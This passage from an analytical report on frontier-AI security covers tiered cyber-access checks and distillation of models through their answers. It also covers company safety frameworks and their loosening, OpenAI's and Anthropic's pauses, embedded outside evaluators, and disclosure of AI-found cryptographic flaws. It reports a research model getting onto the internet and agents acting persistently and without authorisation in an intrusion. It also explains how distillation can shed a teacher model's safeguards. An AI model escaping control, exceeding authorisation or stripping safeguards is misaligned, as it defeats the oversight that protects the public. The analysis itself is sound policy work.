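Giving defenders a head start also requires the developer to distinguish them from attackers, who make similar requests. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with the three described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
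| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, it must also run background checks, control its employees' devices and prove that it does this kind of work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier.

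These checks verify customers' identities but not their intentions. An honest company can have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. Britain's NCSC has already linked cheaper attacks to illegal resellers of access. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval, and Anthropic generally requires approved customers to let it retain their data.

Organisations need approval for Defense access before an emergency. A victim that applied only after discovering an attack like the one on Hugging Face might wait two days, and the agents in that attack did much of their work within 13 hours.

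### Large firms and small organisations

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access to Mythos Preview. A security company with early access can improve its products before its competitors do, and several of the first partners sell security products or cloud services. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June it had roughly 200 partners, at most about 0.1% of that number.

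Small organisations benefit when their suppliers get access. A village clinic that runs Windows is safer if Microsoft fixes Windows, but early access for Microsoft doesn't repair the clinic's own website or reveal that its old server still uses a default password. The entry requirements also favour established firms. A small testing company without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers before it can get Red Team access.

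Since August, Anthropic has let customers use security tools that run Claude Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested fix or an alert (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Because these customers can't ask the model to write an attack, Anthropic can safely serve many more of them. The tools are less useful for work that their designers didn't foresee.

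Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that publishing a model gives everyone access to it but no say in the rules for its use, and that technology available to all often benefits those who are already powerful. For example, employees can't use workplace surveillance software on their boss. This reply is weaker for defensive tools, because a clinic that can find security flaws in its own systems is safer however powerful others are. Shevlane's other suggestion, that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, answers the objection more directly. Anthropic has also proposed that an independent body could host large security projects like Glasswing.

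### Copying a model through its answers

Restrictions on a hosted model lose much of their value if a customer can build a similar model without them. Distillation makes this possible. The customer, or "student's" developer, collects many questions and the teacher's answers to them. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. For an answer of n tokens, the training program tries to minimise

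loss = −[ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>]

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the probability the student gave to the first token the teacher wrote, p<sub>2</sub> is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If the student gave a token a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.6 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.2. Over many answers, the student learns to respond as the teacher would, including to questions that weren't in the collection.

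Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the developer sells the answers used to train the student model. The student has its own weights, so it isn't an exact copy, and it will usually be weaker on subjects that the collected answers don't cover. Paganini (2026) notes in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the technique is legitimate and widely used. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

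A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not have the teacher's safeguards. The teacher's classifiers and account monitoring run on its developer's servers, so the student never acquires them. The student can learn to refuse only if its training data includes refusals, and whoever assembles the data can delete those. The teacher's safeguards keep many dangerous answers out of the data, which should limit what the student learns about weapons. They help less with hacking because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

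In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that distillation can strip away protections, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The protections he mentioned were meant to keep answers politically neutral and truthful, not to prevent attacks.

### The American warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They called distillation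 the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Their warning also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

China had already rejected similar accusations in April, when its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The embassy also said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. Those replies came from the government rather than the companies and predate the more detailed accusations of September.

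Buying billions of tokens would cost far less than training a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fable 5 costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, so ten billion tokens would cost $500,000. But developers usually pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, so the distilled answers can't have replaced pre-training. They more likely helped with later training in skills such as reasoning and programming. The companies also still need chips, which is why an article in Lawfare argues that the United States should combine export controls with measures against distillation.

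### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each customer may ask. With a limit of 1,000 a day, a single account would need more than 35 years to collect the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, but 1,000 accounts would need 13 days. The limit is therefore of little use unless the developer can recognise accounts that belong together. It may also stop an honest company from running a busy service or a researcher from testing the model thoroughly.

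Developers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as long series of systematic questions. According to Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*, Fable 5 sends some requests that look like distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A customer whose request is rerouted by mistake still gets an answer, but a worse one than expected. A university comparing AI models, for example, may send the kind of systematic questions that raise suspicion.

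Developers can also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model, but honest users then lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. Anthropic also turns away companies under Chinese control, which Amodei lists among the decisions that cost it business. Such a rule can exclude a company that only wanted a coding assistant, and a competitor can still try to buy access through an intermediary elsewhere.

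A distilled copy of a model can take customers from its developer, so the developer may be willing to inconvenience honest users more to stop a competitor than to protect other people's computers. Some measures do both. For example, identity checks that expose a network of false accounts can stop a company from copying a model and a gang from using it to attack hospitals.

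## Company safety rules under competition

Identity checks, strict filters and well-guarded data centres take money and time, while many of the benefits go to people outside the company. A developer is most tempted to skip these protections when its new model is ready and a competitor is about to release one. Many companies have therefore written safety frameworks, which set out in advance which dangerous abilities will require stronger protection and what that protection will be.

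### How a safety framework works

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. None came from a Chinese developer, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

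A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer chooses a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models during training and before release to find out whether they are close to the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies a stated level of security to the weights and adds safeguards against misuse.
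4. If those protections aren't ready, it holds back the release or, in more serious cases, stops developing the model.

Companies have been more willing to promise safeguards than to commit to withholding a model or halting its development. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models and eleven cover the security of model weights, but only nine set conditions for withholding a release and eight for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver have conditions for holding back a release but none for halting development.

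A thief can steal a model that never goes on sale, so a rule about theft has to take effect while the model is still in training.

### Security in three frameworks

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link dangerous capabilities to the security of model weights, but they describe the required security differently. The table uses the versions in METR's survey. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and OpenAI was revising its own in August 2026.

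| Developer | Ability that triggers stronger security | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training | Its own standard, ASL-3, aimed at criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies |
| OpenAI (version 2) | A High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Appropriate" controls during development, with further safeguards at Critical |
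| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking or AI research | Recommended levels on RAND's scale, from about 2 to 4 |

Google DeepMind's security rules are the easiest to compare with other companies' because they use a scale that outsiders also use. For models that could give dangerous help with weapons or hacking, the company recommends only about level 2 on that scale, which is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate. It reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. A thief could use such a model to build better ones, so the theft might do more lasting damage.

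Anthropic's standard is more ambitious for weapons, since it is meant to stop organised criminals. OpenAI's wording leaves the most to judgement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough therefore include those responsible for the company's revenue.

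### Changing a rule when it binds

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can also change them. Critics suspect that companies will loosen a rule as soon as it becomes burdensome, and their best-known example is Anthropic's exception for insiders.

Anthropic widened this exception on 14 May 2025, so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or anyone inside the company working for a state. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had a harder time claiming that its security met the standard, because an engineer with access to the weights might have been able to steal them.

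The change has a reasonable defence. The threshold concerned help with weapons for people with basic technical training, few of whom could recruit an engineer at an AI company. Anthropic says its standard excludes attackers that no frontier developer can yet stop. If nobody could meet the old rule, keeping it would have meant withholding Opus 4 while competitors sold similar models.

A disgruntled engineer could leak a model's weights without being recruited by anyone. Posting them online would make them available to everyone, including the people the threshold was meant to guard against. RAND also expects a company that can stop criminal gangs to be able to stop insiders.

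The timing is the more damaging part of the charge. A company may discover in good faith that a rule is unrealistic, often when it first tries to comply. Outsiders then can't tell whether the company has learned something or just wants to release its model. It would help them if a looser rule took effect only six months after its announcement, because a company couldn't then use it for a model that was about to come out.

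Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3 of its framework, which took about a year to develop. The company separated the steps it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and dropped its earlier promise to stop whenever its protections fell short. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Google DeepMind made a similar point in its 2025 framework, warning that its measures might protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

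### Five developers with equivalent models

An invented example shows how much one company's security can achieve. Five developers hold equally capable models, and each has a 2% chance of losing its weights to a thief this year. The chance that at least one model leaks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>5</sup> = 9.6%

Now suppose that some of the developers improve their security enough to cut their own risk to 0.1%.

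| Developers that improve | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| One | 7.9% |
| Two | 6.1% |
| Three | 4.2% |
| Four | 2.4% |
| All five | 0.5% |

The first developer to improve helps outsiders almost as much as the last, because the public's risk falls by a similar amount from each row of the table to the next, between 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points. This weakens the usual argument for waiting until everyone agrees to act, which is that a developer acting alone reduces its own risk by 95% but the public's by less than a fifth.

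In the earlier model of security spending, the same improvement cost the developer about $300 million, far more than it saved the developer. If a leak would cost outsiders $100 billion, the first developer's improvement saves them about $1.8 billion on average, so it is well worth making even if no other developer does the same. But competitors that don't make the improvement can spend the $300 million on chips.

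The percentages depend on three assumptions, and each can fail.

The calculation treats the thefts as independent, but several developers may rent machines from the same data-centre company or use the same flawed software. If one flaw at a shared supplier exposed all five models and there were no other way to steal them, the total risk would be 2%. A developer acting alone could then do nothing about it except leave the supplier. And if a state keeps trying developers until it succeeds, better security at one company only moves the theft to another.

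The example also assumes that the models are equally capable. If one developer is far ahead, attackers gain something new only by stealing from that developer, so it can cut the risk to the public from 2% to 0.1% by improving its own security. A leader therefore can't excuse weak security by pointing to competitors whose security is weaker.

Finally, the example assumes that one leak causes all the damage. This is roughly true if the thief posts the weights online. If thieves keep their copies secret, a second theft may give a second group the capability, so the expected number of thefts is a better measure. That number falls from 0.1 a year to 0.081 if one developer improves and to 0.005 if all do, which hardly changes the conclusion. However, the conclusion would change completely if one of the five published its weights, because everyone would then have the capability however well the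 other four guarded theirs.

### Whether better security encourages racing

Better security could also do harm by encouraging developers to rush. Being first is worth less if competitors can steal the leading model, so a developer that can keep its model to itself may take more risks to build it first.

The size of this effect depends on how likely theft was to begin with. Suppose a lead is worth $50 billion to a developer, but nothing if someone steals the weights. With a 20% chance of theft, the lead is worth $40 billion on average. Cutting the chance to 0.1% adds almost $10 billion to that value, which might well speed up a race. If the chance started at 2%, cutting it to 0.1% adds less than $1 billion. The objection is therefore strongest for protection against the most capable states, which are likely to succeed against today's defences.

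Weak security can encourage racing too. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and wants to spend six weeks on safety work. If its weights are secure, it will still be more than four months ahead afterwards. If a competitor has stolen the weights, the developer has no lead to use for that work, and the competitor has joined the race without paying for the research. Theft can also reveal how close the competitors are. In "Racing to the Precipice", Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a contest mathematically and found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's abilities.

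There is little evidence about how companies act once their lead is secure. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspects that American companies became more willing to slow down in 2026 partly because they had made distillation harder and Chinese competitors were falling behind. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the idea that companies with a safer lead can be more cautious.

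The objection is a good reason to ask developers how they will use the time that security gives them, but it does not justify leaving model weights exposed. The criminals who might steal the weights would attack hospitals whether or not two AI companies were racing.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays, so their conduct can be compared with their rules. OpenAI's first pause followed the intrusion at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other research jobs stayed suspended until engineers could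 move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI also changed its response to alarms after staff let a cyber test continue despite an alert in June. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for it, and that Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for research, which would put OpenAI at a disadvantage that the five-developer example leaves out.

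Here a framework's threshold did affect OpenAI's behavior, since the company's rules require safeguards during development for a Critical model. But nobody can say whether the threshold alone would have been enough, because the company had also just suffered a humiliating incident and described the existing framework as too narrow for what was coming.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so during such a shortage it may cost a company less than it appears to.

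OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model got onto the internet, and this time it stopped training its most advanced models until 1 October. During the pause it postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI was delaying the model over a fault that had recently harmed someone else.

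### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic changed its position within weeks of saying that it did not need to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed what Anthropic had done since. The essay describes several delays with different purposes, which some press reports confused. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week delay to a model's release, but Amodei was writing about pretraining.

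| What Anthropic delayed | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of its weights and its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | During further testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
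| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research on better models | 14 days, as an experiment | To practise limiting how fast AI improves AI |

Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend. The pretraining delay addresses theft most directly, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. The pause in releases addresses misuse by customers, and the limits on internal use address agents that might do damage from inside the company.

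Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the six-week pretraining delay, which he called "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would wait longer if it had not made satisfactory progress by January. He still rejected a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

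### What the critics make of the delays

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the most specific criticism in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's model, the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because pretraining is one step among many, and Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models during the delay.

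The 14-day waiting period sounds less impressive but might have a larger effect. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the automation of research by about two months. All these figures come from a model of a process that has never happened, and the group stresses how uncertain they are.

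Lifland's estimate leaves open whether the six weeks were worthwhile for outsiders worried about theft. If Anthropic used the time to halve the chance of its next model being stolen, they would benefit even if the model arrived only three days later. The estimate is much stronger evidence against the idea that such delays give society time to prepare.

Others doubt that the delay was a sacrifice for Anthropic. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked how anyone could know that the company hadn't just finished pretraining a batch of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public deception. The risk of exposure is some protection, but an employee would find it hard to prove that the company hadn't changed its schedule.

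*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind the delays. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only because they want the job.

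His main objection is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and staying there pushes its competitors to go faster too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. Speeding up the field is worthwhile only if the practices that spread are strong enough, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are still far from that. The insider exception somewhat supports his view, because a competitor that copied Anthropic's security standard would have copied the exception too.

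### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A promise to delay training or restrict a model is more credible if someone outside the company can check it. Until recently, outsiders mostly had to rely on what developers published. Anthropic and OpenAI have now let evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement that bank regulators have long used.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything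 relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

METR had already begun investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the speedup could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

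Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the figure was 1.97.

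In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its investigation, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

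A company can avoid a rule without rewriting it by judging that a borderline model falls just below the rule's threshold. If METR had seen only the public report, the public would probably not have learned how close this judgement was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, since a report on how to speed up research could itself encourage racing. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. They at least know that evidence is missing, because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

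In November, OpenAI started a similar programme with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the scope of each project, work in a secure room on the company's premises, interviews with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay makes sense while engineers fix a flaw that attackers could use. It is harder to justify if the assessors find that the company has broken its own rules, because a new model may be on sale before the public hears about it.

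Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

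METR's findings in November weaken the first of these complaints, since an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to question the company's judgement about a threshold. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The complaint about authority is stronger. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can publish its opinion but cannot punish Anthropic, which can end the arrangement. Ending it would look bad, and that is a real deterrent, but it is weakest when a company has something worse to hide.

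An evaluator's size matters because checking security takes different skills from measuring research. To confirm that Anthropic had used its six weeks well, an evaluator would have to count the copies of the model weights, find out who can access them, and try to get data past the limits on outgoing traffic. METR did none of this in its November investigation because that investigation was about the speed of research.

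Evaluators with wide access also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy might learn one company's secrets by recruiting one of them, or something about both companies by breaking into METR's records. Keeping the evaluators' work on the developers' premises and equipment reduces that danger, but it lets each developer control the machines that outsiders use to examine it.

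## Warning others about dangerous capabilities and discoveries

When a developer or evaluator finds that a new model can do something dangerous, people outside the company can prepare only if someone tells them. If a warning would lead 10,000 hospitals to each spend $20,000 on better defences and avoid an expected loss of $50,000, withholding it leaves them $300 million worse off in total. The developer bears none of that loss, while a warning might harm its business. Silence can harm outsiders even if the developer guards its own model perfectly, because another company's model may soon have the same ability. OpenAI's late report to Australia had this effect on a small scale, since the flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open while the company finished its investigation.

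### How people report software flaws

Software security has an established procedure for warning others about flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the program. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and release it, and then the finder publishes the details. The finder usually sets a deadline, typically 90 days, and may publish even if there is no fix by then.

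Keeping a software flaw private at first gives users a chance to protect themselves before attackers learn of it, and a deadline for publishing it stops maintainers from ignoring the report. If a flaw affects many companies' products, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all and help them publish together.

### A proposal for AI capabilities

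*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a similar system for dangerous AI abilities. Developers would report what they found in their own models, voluntarily or as required by law. Independent researchers could report too, and developers would set up a way to receive their reports. The reports would go to a coordinating office in the US government, which Congress would choose. That office would pass the important ones to working groups of government agencies, with a lead agency for each kind of danger.

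The coordinator would need a common scale to decide which reports are urgent. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that NIST, Carnegie Mellon or the Frontier Model Forum lead its development, ideally modelling it on a method that software security teams already use. Those teams answer a series of questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and how much damage they could do. The answers determine the response, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. An AI version could also include a question about how soon other developers will have the same capability.

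The proposal gives each group of recipients something to do with a warning.

| Recipient | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Assess the danger, protect vulnerable systems, change policy, follow developments abroad |
| AI companies | Reduce the immediate risk and help to develop lasting countermeasures |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Tighten security, keep records, check that customers follow the rules and help to enforce them |
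| Other businesses | Prepare in ways that depend on the danger |

O'Brien and colleagues consider two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with AI companies to use the same ability to defend critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a free biological design tool so that it can really help people design pathogens. The government can't withdraw the tool, so it tracks progress in the field and gradually builds countermeasures.

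Many of the experts interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague rules could lead cautious companies to send the coordinator too many trivial reports, and could lead others not to report at all for fear that legal protections for reporting would not cover them.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't issue a patch for a dangerous capability, so the people at risk have to strengthen their own hospitals, power grids or laboratories. Early access to the model can help them defend against hacking, but there is no equivalent for a model that helps with biological weapons.

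Private warnings work less well when many people are at risk. A software company can fix a flaw for all its users before most of them hear about it. But a coordinator that privately warned every hospital and water company would in effect be telling the public, including the attackers.

The warning is urgent because competitors may soon catch up. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber ability, so a 90-day private period would use up about 40% to 75% of the time available to prepare.

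The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider who wants credit and will publish if the maintainers do nothing, but the first to find a dangerous AI capability is usually the developer, which may prefer that nobody publish. A voluntary system therefore lacks the pressure that makes software disclosure work. The proposal is also limited to American companies and law, so it would not cover Chinese developers.

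### The attack on HAWK

Two discoveries about cryptography in 2026 tested how well AI companies warn others. The first concerned HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone builds a large enough one. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK relied on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The designers disguised a highly structured lattice, and an attacker had to recognise its original shape. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for new standards.

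Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly advised on how to organise the project.

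The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same protection. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected number of steps from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. If the new attack took three hours on some computer, the old one would have taken about 23,000 years.

HAWK-256 was only a practice target for researchers, according to a security vendor's blog post, *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). For the larger HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> steps, still far more than any computer can manage.

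Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Longer keys would have made it safe again, but too inefficient to compete with other schemes. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to change anything.

Others might soon have found the attack even if Anthropic had kept it secret. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. That person may have benefited from Anthropic's publication. But Qtonic Quantum Research Team describes a weaker attack that another researcher developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published.

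### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, it had shown its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers who advise on how to disclose such discoveries. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than older attacks, which were already impractical. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

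A much vaguer warning followed on 2 December. The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agency said in a joint statement with two other cyber offices that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but nobody named the weak algorithms.

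Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and are unrelated to the lattice attack of 30 November. The two companies are withholding their methods.

HAWK was a proposal, so its designers could deal with the problem by withdrawing it. Deployed encryption is harder to replace because it is built into browsers, banking systems and government networks. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish upgrading, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly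 what is wrong, expect upgrading their own systems to take until the first half of 2027.

Delay is costly because spies can store encrypted data now and read it later, which the NSA says adversaries are already preparing to do. Information is at risk if

time until the new encryption is in place + time the information must stay secret > time until attackers can break the old encryption

A hospital that needs five years to change its encryption and must keep records secret for 20 is at risk if attackers can break the old encryption at any time in the next 25 years. Changing a year sooner protects a year's worth of new records, but not those that spies have already copied. Changing late is less risky for digital signatures, because an attacker generally can't use a forged one against a system that has stopped accepting the old scheme.

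### How much to publish

Publishing everything about a weakness in widely used encryption helps people replace the right algorithm quickly, but it also gives attackers the method. The table compares three choices for handling such a weakness, with made-up times measured from its discovery.

| What the discoverer does | Users finish replacing the encryption | Attackers have the method | Time exposed |
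|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Warns without giving details | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Publishes everything | 2.5 years | Immediately | 2.5 years |

Here a vague warning is best. But if a hostile state already had the method, full publication would be best, because users would be exposed for two and a half years rather than three or five. The choice depends heavily on whether attackers already know the method, which the discoverer usually can't find out. Full publication exposed nobody in the case of HAWK, because it had no users.

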